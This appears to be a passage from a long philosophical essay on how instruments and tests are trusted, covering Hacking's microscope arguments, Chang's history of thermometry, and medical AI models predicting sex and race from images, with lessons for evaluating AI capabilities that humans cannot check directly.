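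Votsis instead proposes that an eye is trustworthy because, in suitable conditions, it responds similarly to similar things and differently to different things, and because people who act on its output tend to succeed. Electron microscopes can meet both criteria. This seems a better test than van Fraassen's because it concerns how well a detector works rather than whether it is part of a human body.

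### The same dots from different physics

Ian Hacking asked "Do We See Through a Microscope?" in a 1981 article and gave his fullest example in *Microscopes*, a chapter of *Representing and Intervening* (1983). Electron microscopes show small dots in blood platelets, which biologists call dense bodies. The dots might have been artefacts, meaning features that the instrument or the preparation adds to the image. This was a reasonable worry. In 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat banned microscopes from his laboratory because their images were so poor, and as late as the 1860s microscopists were debating whether certain globules, which turned out to be artefacts, belonged to living matter.

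Hacking's colleague Richard Skaer tested whether the dense bodies were artefacts by mounting slices of platelet on a metal grid with a letter in each square. He photographed the slices with an electron microscope, then stained them and photographed them again with a fluorescence microscope. He used the letters to find the same part of the same cell in both pictures, and the dots appeared in the same arrangement each time. Skaer had expected to prove that they were artefacts, but within five minutes of examining the pictures he knew he was wrong.

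The *argument from independent instruments* relies on two instruments whose physical processes have almost nothing in common. One detects electrons passing through the specimen, and the other detects light that the stained specimen gives off. A fault in one therefore gives no reason to expect a matching fault in the other. Suppose a square of the grid has 100 places where a dot could appear, and each instrument adds five false dots at random. They would choose the same five places about once in 75 million trials. Hacking says it would be a preposterous coincidence for two such processes to repeatedly produce the same arrangement of dots if the dots were not in the cell.

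The calculation depends on the assumption that the faults are independent. If cutting the slice had damaged it, the damage would show up in both pictures. Agreement between the two microscopes rules out faults specific to one microscope, but it doesn't rule out faults introduced earlier.

Van Fraassen replied that the argument depends on an unstated premise, which he rejects, that a persistent similarity must have a true explanation. He can say that the pictures match, and that a theory that includes dense bodies correctly predicts that future pictures will match, without saying that dense bodies exist. Seager calls the reply "formally correct yet fundamentally unsatisfying". Skaer wanted to know whether the dots came from the cell or from the microscope, and an agnostic would have to leave that question open even after the best test anyone could devise.

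### The made-to-order grid

Hacking bases a second argument on how the lettered grid is made. Its makers draw a large grid in pen and ink, shrink it photographically, and deposit metal on the result. The finished disc is barely visible to the naked eye, but through almost any microscope the letters appear exactly as the makers drew them. Hacking says he knows the image is accurate "because we made the grid to be just that way". If the image were wrong, the process must have failed to produce a lettered grid, and a dozen kinds of microscope using unrelated physics must all show one anyway.

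Van Fraassen objects that Hacking's phrase "we made it that way" assumes the point in dispute. People know what they drew and how they shrank it, but the result is too small for them to see whether the letters were preserved. This is a fair objection to Hacking's wording. But people chose the grid's pattern before any microscope produced an image of it, which was not true of the dense bodies. A fault shared by all the microscopes could therefore explain the grid's images only if it put a P wherever somebody had drawn a P.

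In *Constructive Empiricism Now*, van Fraassen (2001) compared microscope images with rainbows. People can see and photograph a rainbow, but there is no coloured arch in the sky, and two people standing apart see it in different places. He calls such things "public hallucinations". Some of them, such as a tree's reflection in a lake, do picture real objects. We know this because we can also look at the tree and check how the reflection lines up with it. With a microscope, he argues, we can only suppose that there is an object and that the image lines up with it in the same way.

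He adds that he doesn't much mind if readers reject this account of optical microscopes, so long as they accept it for electron microscopes. This concession weakens his position more than he suggests, because fluorescence microscopes are optical. If people can observe dense bodies with one, they can compare what they observe with the electron microscope's picture, which is the check he said was possible for the tree and impossible for the microscope. The check works only for objects large enough for both instruments, but it gives people some reason to trust the electron microscope with smaller ones.

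### What success and failure show

Hilary Putnam's *no-miracles argument* is a more general case for realism. He argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. If he is right, we would be justified in believing that the unseen object of an instrument that keeps giving successful predictions exists and is roughly as the theory describes it.

Van Fraassen answers that current theories succeed because scientists discarded the ones that failed. This explains why the theories fit the results used to select them, but it helps less with why some also predict new kinds of results.

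The *pessimistic induction* supports the opposite conclusion. Scientists have rejected many successful theories as false, so they will probably reject today's successful theories too. If this argument is right, we could rely on an instrument's readings while expecting the account of what it measures to change. Van Fraassen can't use the argument, because he doesn't believe in induction. John Norton objects more fundamentally, in *Realism*, that it discounts the present evidence for every science without examining any of it.

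A case Hacking reports suggests that each argument is partly right. Scientists used the field emission microscope to make pictures of ring-shaped molecules, and thought the pictures were in effect shadows. They later learned that diffraction produced the pictures. Their theory of the instrument had been wrong, as a pessimist would expect, but they went on believing in the rings. People can therefore keep trusting an instrument after they reject their theory of how it works. They also relied on thermometers before anyone had a good theory of temperature.

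### A capability is not a very small object

A capability is a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain conditions. Fragility is a simpler example. Anyone can see a glass and watch it break, but nobody sees its fragility, and sharper eyes wouldn't help. One of Churchland's humanoids could perhaps inspect every transistor in a computer, but it would still have to infer from them what the system would do with a new problem.

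Human abilities are as invisible as a machine's. People see a woman swim a length of the pool and infer that she can swim. If invisibility were a good reason to doubt that a machine has some superhuman ability, it would be an equally good reason to doubt that anyone can swim. Whether psychological attributes such as intelligence are real is a separate dispute.

Van Fraassen reads claims about what could or would happen as claims about what fits the models of an accepted theory, with no commitment to possibilities in the world itself. This would let him accept an ability–difficulty model as long as it fits all the scores that systems ever actually get, without believing in any ability behind them. But he relies on such claims himself when he says what is observable. *The Deep Black Sea* (2005) points out that a living *Tyrannosaurus rex* counts as observable because anyone standing in front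 of one would see it. So he can't dismiss capabilities merely for involving claims about what would happen.

The arguments from Maxwell's series and Churchland's humanoids depend on the object being visible to someone. Each step in Maxwell's series gives a better view, but even the best view can't show a disposition. Both arguments still apply to a system's answers. A being that could follow a proof too long for any human would see whether it was correct, and could give Systems A and B their true scores. Under van Fraassen's rule, people who did not admit this being to their community would have to treat it as an instrument, just as if they were using a machine grader whose verdicts they couldn't confirm by reading.

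Hacking's argument from independent instruments still applies to capabilities that humans can't perceive, because it doesn't require anyone to see the object. If two unrelated tests each rank ten systems without ties, the chance that the rankings match by luck is 1 in 3,628,800. But two tests of AI systems are rarely as different as an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. Similar people may have written them, and both may have been in a system's training data. Even real agreement shows only that something about the systems affects both scores. In the leaderboard that Kearns reanalysed, this appeared to be largely model size. Hacking could ignore this problem because he didn't claim to know what dense bodies were, but anyone who says that a test measures reasoning has to address it.

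The grid argument still applies to AI, but less strongly. The equivalent would be to train a known ability into a model, then check whether the test detects it, much like the interventions that Stanford AIMS Lab recommends. Van Fraassen's objection has force here, because calling the result "the model we trained to reason" would assume what the test is supposed to establish. Photographic reduction reliably preserves shapes, but training a model to reason may only teach it to imitate reasoning on familiar problems.

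The no-miracles argument and the pessimistic induction do not depend on whether something can be seen, so they apply to capabilities much as they apply to electrons. If a score predicts success on tasks quite unlike those in the test, the best explanation may be an ability that all the tasks require. But the predictions could remain good even after researchers stopped believing in a single ability called "reasoning".

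How much this matters depends on what people mean by a capability. Maxwell's philosophers translated "there are crobes on this article" into statements about who would fall ill after touching it, which left out the organisms. Claims about capabilities are already statements of this kind, such as that a system will usually solve a certain type of problem when given one. People who mean only this need evidence only that the predictions hold. Those who follow Borsboom in saying that the ability causes the scores also need evidence that something in the system makes the predictions come true.

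## Thermometers: checking an instrument without a prior standard

The makers of the first thermometers had no trusted thermometer to check them against. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, asks in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how they could have known the readings were right. Anyone who builds the first test of an ability faces much the same problem.

### How an instrument came to overrule the senses

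The first standard was how hot things felt. People noticed that fluids expanded when they became hotter to the touch, and used this to build *thermoscopes*, instruments that show which of two things is hotter without assigning numbers. The main reason to trust a thermoscope was that it agreed with touch in clear cases, such as fire and snow.

Thermoscopes then contradicted touch. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, describes someone who moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into lukewarm water. The lukewarm water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope gives the same reading throughout. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac 2019) mentions caves, which feel warmer in winter than in summer although thermoscopes show the opposite.

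An instrument can correct the sense that gave people a reason to trust it. In the case of the two hands, touch alone reveals the error, because the same water can't be both cool and warm. The caves are a harder case, since someone who visits one in January and again in July notices no contradiction. People had to prefer the thermoscope for other reasons, for example because different observers got the same reading. Chang calls the relation between the two standards the "principle of respect". The new standard has to agree with the old one well enough (nobody would have accepted a thermoscope that ranked snow above fire), but it can correct the old one in particular cases.

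To turn an ordering of temperatures into numbers, thermometer makers needed *fixed points*, events that always happen at the same temperature. In 1693 Edmond Halley complained that every workman kept his own standards. Isaac Newton used melting snow and the heat of blood, and others proposed melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water that a motionless hand could bear. A thermoscope is enough to test such proposals, because the tester only has to check that its fluid returns to the same mark each time the event is repeated.

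The boiling point of water varied more than one might expect. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* reports that when the Royal Society set up a committee on the problem in 1776, even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point. Differences in air pressure explained only part of this. Jean-André De Luc, a committee member, had once spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air, and the airless water reached 112.2°C before it boiled. In 1812 Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and at 100°C in a metal one.

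Steam had a steadier temperature than boiling water. In 1842 François Marcet heated water to more than 105°C before it boiled, but the steam above it was only a few tenths of a degree over 100°C. Around 1880, however, John Aitken showed that dust-free steam can cool below its usual condensation temperature without condensing. The steam point had been reliable because ordinary, unfiltered air contains dust. Instrument makers had used it successfully for about a century without knowing what kept it fixed, so they couldn't have known when it would fail.

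### The problem of nomic measurement

Two fixed points give a thermometer its 0 and its 100. Makers filled in the rest by dividing the distance between the two marks into 100 equal parts, which gives the right temperatures only if the fluid expands evenly. Different fluids can't all expand evenly, because thermometers that contain them disagree:

| Mercury (°C) | Alcohol (°C) | Water (°C) |
|---|---|---|
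| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

At these points the thermometers rank things in the same order from coldest to hottest, but the sizes of the steps between them differ. On the mercury thermometer, the step from the second row to the third is as large as the step from the third to the fourth. On the alcohol thermometer the two steps are 22 and 26 degrees, and on the water thermometer they are 21 and 31.

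To find out which fluid expands evenly, someone would have to compare its volume with the true temperature, which only a thermometer could supply. Chang calls this the *problem of nomic measurement* ("nomic" means relating to laws). As NYU's notes explain, people want to measure a quantity X that they can't observe directly, so they infer it from something they can observe, Y, using a law of the form X = f(Y). But they can't discover or test f by experiment, because they would need to know the values of both X and Y. In a mercury thermometer, Y is the height of the mercury, and f is the assumption of even expansion. The same problem faces anyone who wants to know whether ten points on a benchmark represent as much ability at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

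An *operationalist* would say that each kind of thermometer defines its own quantity, so the three columns measure three different things and don't conflict. A *conventionalist* believes in one quantity but thinks people have to choose its standard. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains, Ernst Mach held that there is no fact about which fluid expands more evenly until somebody picks one as the standard. A more sophisticated conventionalist would pick the instrument that makes the laws of heat simplest. A *realist* thinks temperature has a true value whatever people choose, so at most one of the columns can be right.

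All three positions have a problem. If every kind of thermometer defines its own quantity, no kind can be inaccurate, however strange its readings. If the standard is an arbitrary choice, it is hard to explain why scientists kept replacing it and called the new standards more accurate. Realists can explain both, but they seem to have no way of finding the right answer they believe exists.

De Luc thought he could check thermometers by mixing measured amounts of freezing and boiling water and taking the true temperature of the mixture to be the weighted average. Equal amounts should give the halfway point, which was 40 on his scale of 80 degrees. His mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol thermometer 33.7 and the water thermometer 19.2, so he concluded that mercury was the right liquid for thermometers. However, his calculation assumes that warming water by one degree takes the same amount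 of heat at any temperature. John Dalton argued that such mixtures must be hotter than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy's theory implied that they must be colder. To settle the matter, they would have had to measure how much heat water absorbs at different temperatures, which required a thermometer they could already trust.

Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to get the answer from theory. In 1821 he argued that the pressure P of a gas is proportional to ρ²c² and its temperature T to ρc², where ρ is the density of the gas and c is the amount of free caloric, a supposed fluid of heat, in each molecule. P is then proportional to ρT, so at constant pressure the volume of a gas is proportional to its temperature, which would make air thermometers correct. Physicists now accept this law for gases at low pressure, but they don't believe in caloric. The argument gave Laplace's contemporaries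 no more reason to trust air thermometers than they had to trust the caloric theory.

### Regnault's test of comparability

Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, set the more modest requirement that a type of thermometer be *comparable*, meaning that all thermometers of that type give the same reading in the same circumstances. One can check this without a theory of heat or knowledge of the true temperatures.

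Regnault found that mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at the same temperature. When an air thermometer read 150°C, they differed by up to 0.6°C, and when it read 350°C, one read 354.0°C and another 360.5°C. He also compared air thermometers filled with air at different densities, and up to 340°C they never differed by more than 0.3°C. Not every gas could replace air. A thermometer filled with a sulphurous gas read 317.7°C when the air thermometer read 320.7°C. Regnault concluded that above 100°C the air thermometer was the only instrument anyone could use with confidence.

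The test assumes that a real physical property can't have two different values in the same situation, which Chang calls the "principle of single value". If that is right, 354.0°C and 360.5°C can't both be the temperature, so at least one well-made mercury thermometer is wrong. Regnault could show this without knowing the true temperature.

Passing the test proves much less. If a type of thermometer read T²/100 at a true temperature of T°C, all thermometers of that type would agree with each other perfectly and be correct at 0°C and 100°C, but they would read 25 at 50°C. Real water thermometers behave much like this. If the mercury readings in the table are roughly right, the formula gives 6, 25 and 56 where the water thermometer read 5, 26 and 57. Comparability is a form of reliability, and the two graders who accept every plausible answer from Systems A and B would pass an equivalent test.

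Air expands about twenty times as much as mercury for the same rise in temperature, so differences in the glass affect air thermometers much less. This advantage has little to do with whether air expands evenly. Regnault was also lucky that his test singled out one type of thermometer. Two types could both have been comparable and still disagreed with each other, or every type could have failed. Regnault's comparisons could not show that air expands evenly. De Luc's mixtures could in principle have shown this for mercury, but only to people who shared his assumptions about heat.

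Regnault even used mercury thermometers in his air thermometer, to measure the temperature of the air in its thin tubes. He had shown that mercury thermometers were unreliable at high temperatures, but the tubes held little air and weren't very hot, so the resulting error was small. His test also depended only on whether the finished instruments agreed.

### Furnaces and frozen mercury

Even a comparable instrument has a limited range. Mercury freezes at about −40°C and boils at 357°C. On an expedition to Siberia that began in 1733, Johann Gmelin saw his mercury thermometer fall to −120°F, about −84°C. The reading was far too low because the mercury had frozen, but Gmelin remarked that the thermometer was not subject to the same deception as the senses.

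The potter Josiah Wedgwood needed to measure kilns much hotter than boiling mercury. In 1782 he proposed using pieces of clay, which shrink in the fire, and he expressed the shrinkage in degrees of his own. To convert these to Fahrenheit he used the expansion of a piece of silver, because the range of the silver overlapped with mercury's at the low end and with the clay's at the high end. He concluded that his zero was 1,077°F and that each of his degrees was worth 130°F. Cast iron melted at 130 on the clay scale, which gave

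1,077 + 130 × 130 = 17,977°F

The modern value is between about 2,100 and 2,190°F.

Others struggled to reproduce Wedgwood's clay pieces. Critics also thought he had set both his zero and the size of his degree too high, and saw no reason to believe that clay shrinks evenly. They were right. By the modern values in NYU's table, one of his degrees equals about 28°F between red heat and the melting point of gold, but only about 2°F between the melting points of gold and cast iron. Wedgwood's clay scale also placed the melting point of gold above that of copper, although copper's is slightly higher, and no conversion into Fahrenheit could have corrected that error.

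Wedgwood's critics had to check his temperatures against other methods, because they didn't have modern values. They timed how long a hot object took to cool, measured how much ice it melted, used the expansion of platinum, or built air thermometers out of gold or platinum. These methods depended on unproved assumptions, for example that platinum expands evenly, or that a piece of metal gives up the same amount of heat for every degree it cools. Regnault's tests of air thermometers came later and stopped at around 340°C. Chang thinks each of the rival standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength lay "in their agreement with each other".

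The rival methods didn't agree closely. Their estimates of the melting point ranged from 1,601 to 3,479°F for cast iron and from 1,301 to 2,590°F for gold. But all of these were far below Wedgwood's figures of 17,977°F for iron and 5,237°F for gold.

This kind of agreement is stronger evidence when the methods rely on unrelated assumptions, as Hacking's two microscopes did. The furnace methods relied on partly related ones. Most depended on a regularity observed at moderate temperatures continuing to hold in the furnace. If many materials had behaved differently at red heat, several methods could have gone wrong together. The critics had good reason to reject Wedgwood's figure for cast iron, but little reason to trust their own figures beyond the first digit.

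Thermometers agreed much more closely at the cold end. In 1837 Claude Pouillet compared a thermocouple, which uses the electric current across a junction of two metals to indicate temperature, with an air thermometer. He then used the thermocouple to measure the freezing point of mercury and got −40.5°C. Six alcohol thermometers read within half a degree of that.

Two instruments that agree where their ranges overlap could still measure different things elsewhere. The physicist Percy Bridgman faced this problem when he produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before him. All the existing gauges broke down, so he had to keep devising new ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) reports that he concluded that a different set of measuring operations is strictly a different concept, and that agreement in the overlap is only a practical reason for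 keeping the same name.

Bridgman's rule seems too strict. Wedgwood converted his degrees into Fahrenheit, which he probably wouldn't have done if he had thought that kiln heat and room heat were different quantities. People already had beliefs about furnace heat that didn't depend on any thermometer, for example that a fire that melts copper is hotter than one that melts only lead. Norsen (2010) argues in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change* that the concept of temperature kept its meaning through two radical changes in the surrounding theory.

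Bridgman's worry still applies to anyone who extends a scale by linking one instrument to the next. Ho and colleagues' scale for AI models connects easy benchmarks to hard ones through models tested on both, much as Wedgwood used silver to connect the mercury thermometer to his clay one. An error in such a link grows as the scale extends further beyond it. If Wedgwood had calculated that one of his degrees equalled 120°F instead of 130°F, his figure for cast iron would have been 1,300°F lower.

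### Epistemic iteration

Chang calls the general process *epistemic iteration*. People begin with a standard that they know may be faulty, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first.

NYU's notes give the example of Daniel Fahrenheit, who wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, but the vessel he mixed them in warmed or cooled the mixture. He could have avoided this by first bringing the vessel to the mixture's temperature, but that was the temperature he was trying to find. Chang suggests starting with a guess at that temperature. Suppose the fluids alone would settle at 60 degrees and the vessel makes up a tenth of the total heat capacity. If the vessel starts at 50 degrees, the result is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 59. Starting the vessel at 59 gives 59.9, and starting it at 59.9 gives 59.99.

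This works because each round reduces the error to a tenth of what it was. If each round made the error larger, repetition would do harm. Iteration can bring the vessel and the mixture to the same temperature even if the thermometer's degrees are uneven, but it won't correct the degrees, so the final number still depends on the thermometer.

Scientists used a longer process of the same kind to decide between the thermometers. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined an absolute scale of temperature in terms of heat engines. An ideal engine working between a hot temperature and a cold one can turn at most

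1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

of the heat it takes in into work, whatever fluid it uses. Between 400 and 300 kelvins, for example, the limit is 25%. *The Problem of Coordination* (2025), a preprint, explains that this scale coincides with that of a thermometer containing an ideal gas. Real gases deviate from the ideal, so scientists had to correct gas thermometers for the deviations, and they used imperfect gas thermometers to work out the corrections. Chang compares this kind of progress to looking through his glasses and seeing that they are scratched.

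He thinks we have to judge such progress by merits such as consistency, precision and scope, because nobody can compare a reading with the temperature itself to see how close it is to the truth. Isaac replies that nothing scientists chose could bring repeated readings closer together if nature weren't stable at the point they were measuring. He also points out that very different methods, based on the jiggling of small particles, the charge on oil drops and the blue of the sky, gave similar values for the number of particles in a mole of a substance. He concludes that successful measurements reveal real fixed points and the distances between them.

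Precision seems to be good evidence that the fixed points are real, but it can't establish the distances between temperatures. The imaginary thermometers that read T²/100 could be extremely precise and still put 50°C a quarter of the way from freezing to boiling. Evidence about distances has to come from agreement between instruments that work in different ways.

### What carries over to tests of ability

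Bringmann and Eronen (2016), in *Heating up the measurement debate*, apply the history of temperature to psychology. They think psychologists should study the causal mechanisms behind their measurements and pay more attention to robustness, which is roughly whether different ways of measuring give the same result. They also argue that good science can start from relatively bad measurements, and that its later success in explaining things can help justify those measurements. Chang and Barwich (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, make a similar case for tests of people's sense of smell. They say these tests face the same kinds of problems as physical measurements and improve through the same kind of iteration.

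People who evaluate AI systems can follow some of this advice, and they have an advantage over psychologists because a stored model doesn't change and can serve as a fixed point. If an old model scores higher after somebody revises a test, the test has become easier.

Measuring temperature, however, relied on physical laws, and mental abilities may not follow any such laws. Two objects in contact end up at the same temperature, and if each of two objects is in equilibrium with a third, they are in equilibrium with each other. *The Problem of Coordination* treats this regularity as enough to explain why people can measure temperature. Psychologists know of nothing like it for reasoning. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, also separates the question of whether abilities are quantities from the task of building an instrument to measure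 them.

This objection is weaker for the early history. Regnault chose the air thermometer without relying on a theory of heat, and Thomson's definition came afterwards. Physicists discovered many of the laws of heat with thermometers they couldn't yet justify, and researchers could make similar discoveries about ability with tests they can't yet justify.

But Regnault did need the principle of single value, which implies that if two thermometers in the same bath disagree, at least one is wrong. That principle is harder to accept for abilities. Two reasoning tests may rank the same two AI systems differently and both be correct, because the tests may measure different abilities. Evaluators therefore need separate evidence that both tests measure the same ability before they can reject one because of disagreement, as Regnault rejected mercury thermometers.

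## Medical images: signals that experts cannot see

Regnault could compare his thermometers only with other thermometers, but researchers who test medical AI can often get the correct answers from a source other than the image. A hospital records its patients' sex and age, and it may later learn which of them had cancer. Researchers can therefore check a model's answers even when no doctor could have given them from the image.

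### Sex from the retina

In an early example from Google, *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. They tested the networks on 12,026 other patients from a British health study and 999 from an American eye-screening service. In both groups, the networks predicted the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97.

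Here, the AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC is a different measure from accuracy, the percentage of patients the model classifies correctly. If the scores of men and women follow bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.97 corresponds to an accuracy of about 91%.

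The same method did much worse on other facts about the patients. It predicted smoking with an AUC of 0.71, and its estimates of long-term blood sugar were off by an average of 1.39 percentage points, compared with 1.67 for guessing the mean for every patient. These weak results make the strong one more believable because they show that the method doesn't score well on everything. However, both test groups came from the same two sources as the training photographs, so the result doesn't show that the networks would work on photographs from other sources.

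Poplin and colleagues asked ophthalmologists to describe heat maps of the regions that mattered to a prediction, but not to guess anyone's sex themselves. The maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But the maps came from separate, less powerful networks, which may not have used the same regions as the accurate ones. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, a later study that also predicted sex successfully, cites evidence that ophthalmologists do no better than chance at this task. The features behind the prediction are still "elusive", according to *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*.

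### Race from X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. They treat race as a social category rather than a biological one. Their three collections of chest X-rays each contained more than 220,000 images. The networks reached AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 in the main experiments when tested on new patients from the collection they had trained on, and 0.91 to 0.98 when tested on a different collection.

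Gichoya and colleagues then looked for *confounders*, differences between the groups in the data that a network could be using instead. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and patients' diagnoses predicted it with an AUC of at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, to exclude information about bone density, left the network's AUC at about 0.95. However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75, which fits this pattern less well.

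The signal was also hard to remove. In most cases, networks did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. They still did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays.

There is less evidence about what experts can do with ordinary X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues describe a widespread but tacit belief among radiologists that recognising a patient's race is almost impossible. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* reports that radiologists do no better than chance at the task. But as *RadDiff* (2026) points out, nobody trains them to do it. They may fail only because they lack practice, so testing them after training with feedback would better show what they can perceive.

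### What the networks respond to

Gichoya and colleagues doubted that the networks relied on local differences in how hospitals take X-rays, because the networks worked across hospitals. Later research makes that explanation more plausible. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) used two popular datasets to show that technical settings for taking and processing the images influence predictions of race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reviews evidence that the direction of the X-ray beam is a major contributor. It also cites a study by Burns and colleagues that predicted race from a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey, which discards all the anatomy. A signal that radiologists cannot see can therefore be simple enough to find by counting pixels.

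*RadDiff* concludes that confounders outside the body largely drive these predictions. Finding a difference between two groups of images isn't enough to show this, because the network may be using another difference. Experiments that remove part of the image provide stronger evidence. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports that cropping heart MRI scans tightly around the heart reduced the accuracy of race prediction almost to chance. The signal in those scans therefore came mostly from outside the heart, but it could still have come from elsewhere in the body.

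Sutariya and Petersen tried cropping chest X-rays to the lungs. They trained a network to diagnose disease and tested how well its internal features predicted race. Cropping lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.59 on X-rays from another hospital and made no real difference on X-rays from the original hospital. These figures are far below those of Gichoya and colleagues because the network was trained to recognise diseases rather than race.

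*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that AI predictions of age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart remained accurate at other institutions, while predictions of race were less accurate to begin with and didn't transfer well. Doctors already know that hearts differ by age and sex.

Even a visible difference can be hard to explain. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes a method that changes an X-ray until the network's prediction changes, so that experts can see which features affect it. Higher collarbones made the network less likely to predict that a patient was Black. The experts considered two explanations, the direction of the X-ray beam and curvature of the spine, but both implied the opposite relationship.

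### Real patterns and artefacts

Researchers have had a similar dispute about *adversarial examples*, images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a network's answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues argued that these images can fool networks because networks use patterns that people can't see but that do predict the right answer. They altered photographs so that, for instance, a network classified a dog as a cat, and then labelled the picture "cat". The new collection looked mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained only on it classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, so the invisible alterations must have contained information about real cats and dogs.

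The philosopher Cameron Buckner accepted in 2020 that such patterns may be predictive, but asked whether they are real features of the world or artefacts of how networks process images. This is much like Skaer's question about the dots in blood platelets. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle Buckner's question, because the ordinary photographs came from the same source as the altered ones. A quirk in how someone collected or compressed the pictures could predict the labels in both.

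An artefact can even be useful. Hospitals often use portable machines to X-ray patients who are too ill to stand, so a network could predict illness from traces that the machine leaves in the image. This would work until the hospital bought different machines or began to use portable ones for everyone.

Researchers could test whether a pattern comes from the patient's body or from the way the image was made by imaging the same patients with different machines and settings. If the prediction for each patient stays the same, the pattern probably comes from the body, but if the prediction changes with the setting, the pattern comes from the way the image was made. To show that the pattern isn't peculiar to neural networks, researchers would need a method that works differently, such as measuring the optic disc directly, for the same reason that Skaer needed a second microscope. By these standards,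 the evidence for a bodily signal is stronger for sex than for race, although nobody seems to have identified the signal in the retina.

The AUCs still show that networks can predict recorded race from these X-rays. The scores alone don't support the stronger claim that networks can see race in the body.

### Labels from records and labels from readers

Researchers could measure these abilities because the labels came from records. Suppose ophthalmologists had instead labelled each retinal photograph "male" or "female" by eye. If they did no better than chance, their labels would be as uninformative as the coin tosses used to grade Systems A and B, and a perfect network would on average score no better than one that guessed.

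Developers often grade diagnostic models against experts' judgments. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, observes that people have considered a medical model effective if its recommendations match those of experienced doctors, and that this stops working when the model surpasses them. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines an AI system that detects a cancer on a scan a year before any person could diagnose it. If radiologists' labels are the standard, this correct detection counts as a false alarm and lowers the model's score.

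Here is an invented example. Of 10,000 women who have mammograms, 60 have a cancer that radiologists can see and 20 have one that they can't. Doctors diagnose all 20 of the hidden cancers within the next year. Two models read the same mammograms:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Visible cancers flagged | 55 | 57 |
| Hidden cancers flagged | 15 | 0 |
| Healthy women flagged | 100 | 100 |
| **Scored against radiologists' labels** | | |
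| Cancers found | 55 of 60 (92%) | 57 of 60 (95%) |
| False alarms | 115 | 100 |
| **Scored against later diagnoses** | | |
| Cancers found | 70 of 80 (88%) | 57 of 80 (71%) |
| False alarms | 100 | 100 |

If we score the two models' predictions against the radiologists' labels, Model Y finds more cancers and raises fewer false alarms than Model X. If we score the same predictions against the later diagnoses, Model X finds 13 more cancers than Model Y and raises the same number of false alarms.

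Later diagnoses are an imperfect criterion too. If a hidden cancer grew too slowly to be diagnosed within the year, Model X's correct flag would count as a false alarm. A cancer that began after the mammogram would count as a miss, though there was nothing to find. Manheim also raises a harder case, in which an AI system recommends a treatment that doctors wrongly reject. If no patient receives the treatment, there is no outcome to score the recommendation by.

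### Screening with later outcomes

Breast screening researchers check later diagnoses, though Manheim thinks it unlikely that anyone would bother. They study *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a negative mammogram and the next screening round.

Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, collected the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers. They scored each examination from 1 to 10 with a commercial AI system that gives the top score to about a tenth of all screening mammograms. Two radiologists then reviewed the mammograms, knowing that every woman had later developed cancer, and still couldn't see 260 of the cancers.

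The system had given the top score to 47 of those 260 examinations, or 18%. If its scores were unrelated to hidden cancers, about 26 would have received the top score. This suggests that the system used information the radiologists lacked, but it may not have detected the tumours. Most of the women had dense breasts, which are a risk factor for interval cancer, and the system may simply give such breasts higher scores.

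Lång and colleagues estimated that the system could have reduced interval cancers by up to 19%. They counted only the 83 cancers that the system gave its top score and marked in the right place, and that radiologists could see in retrospect. This was a sensible estimate of what radiologists could achieve with the system's help, but it is an incomplete measure of the system's own ability because it excludes cancers that people couldn't see.

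The choice of criterion also affects whether a system appears to have improved. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial model. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the figures for interval cancers were nearly the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%.

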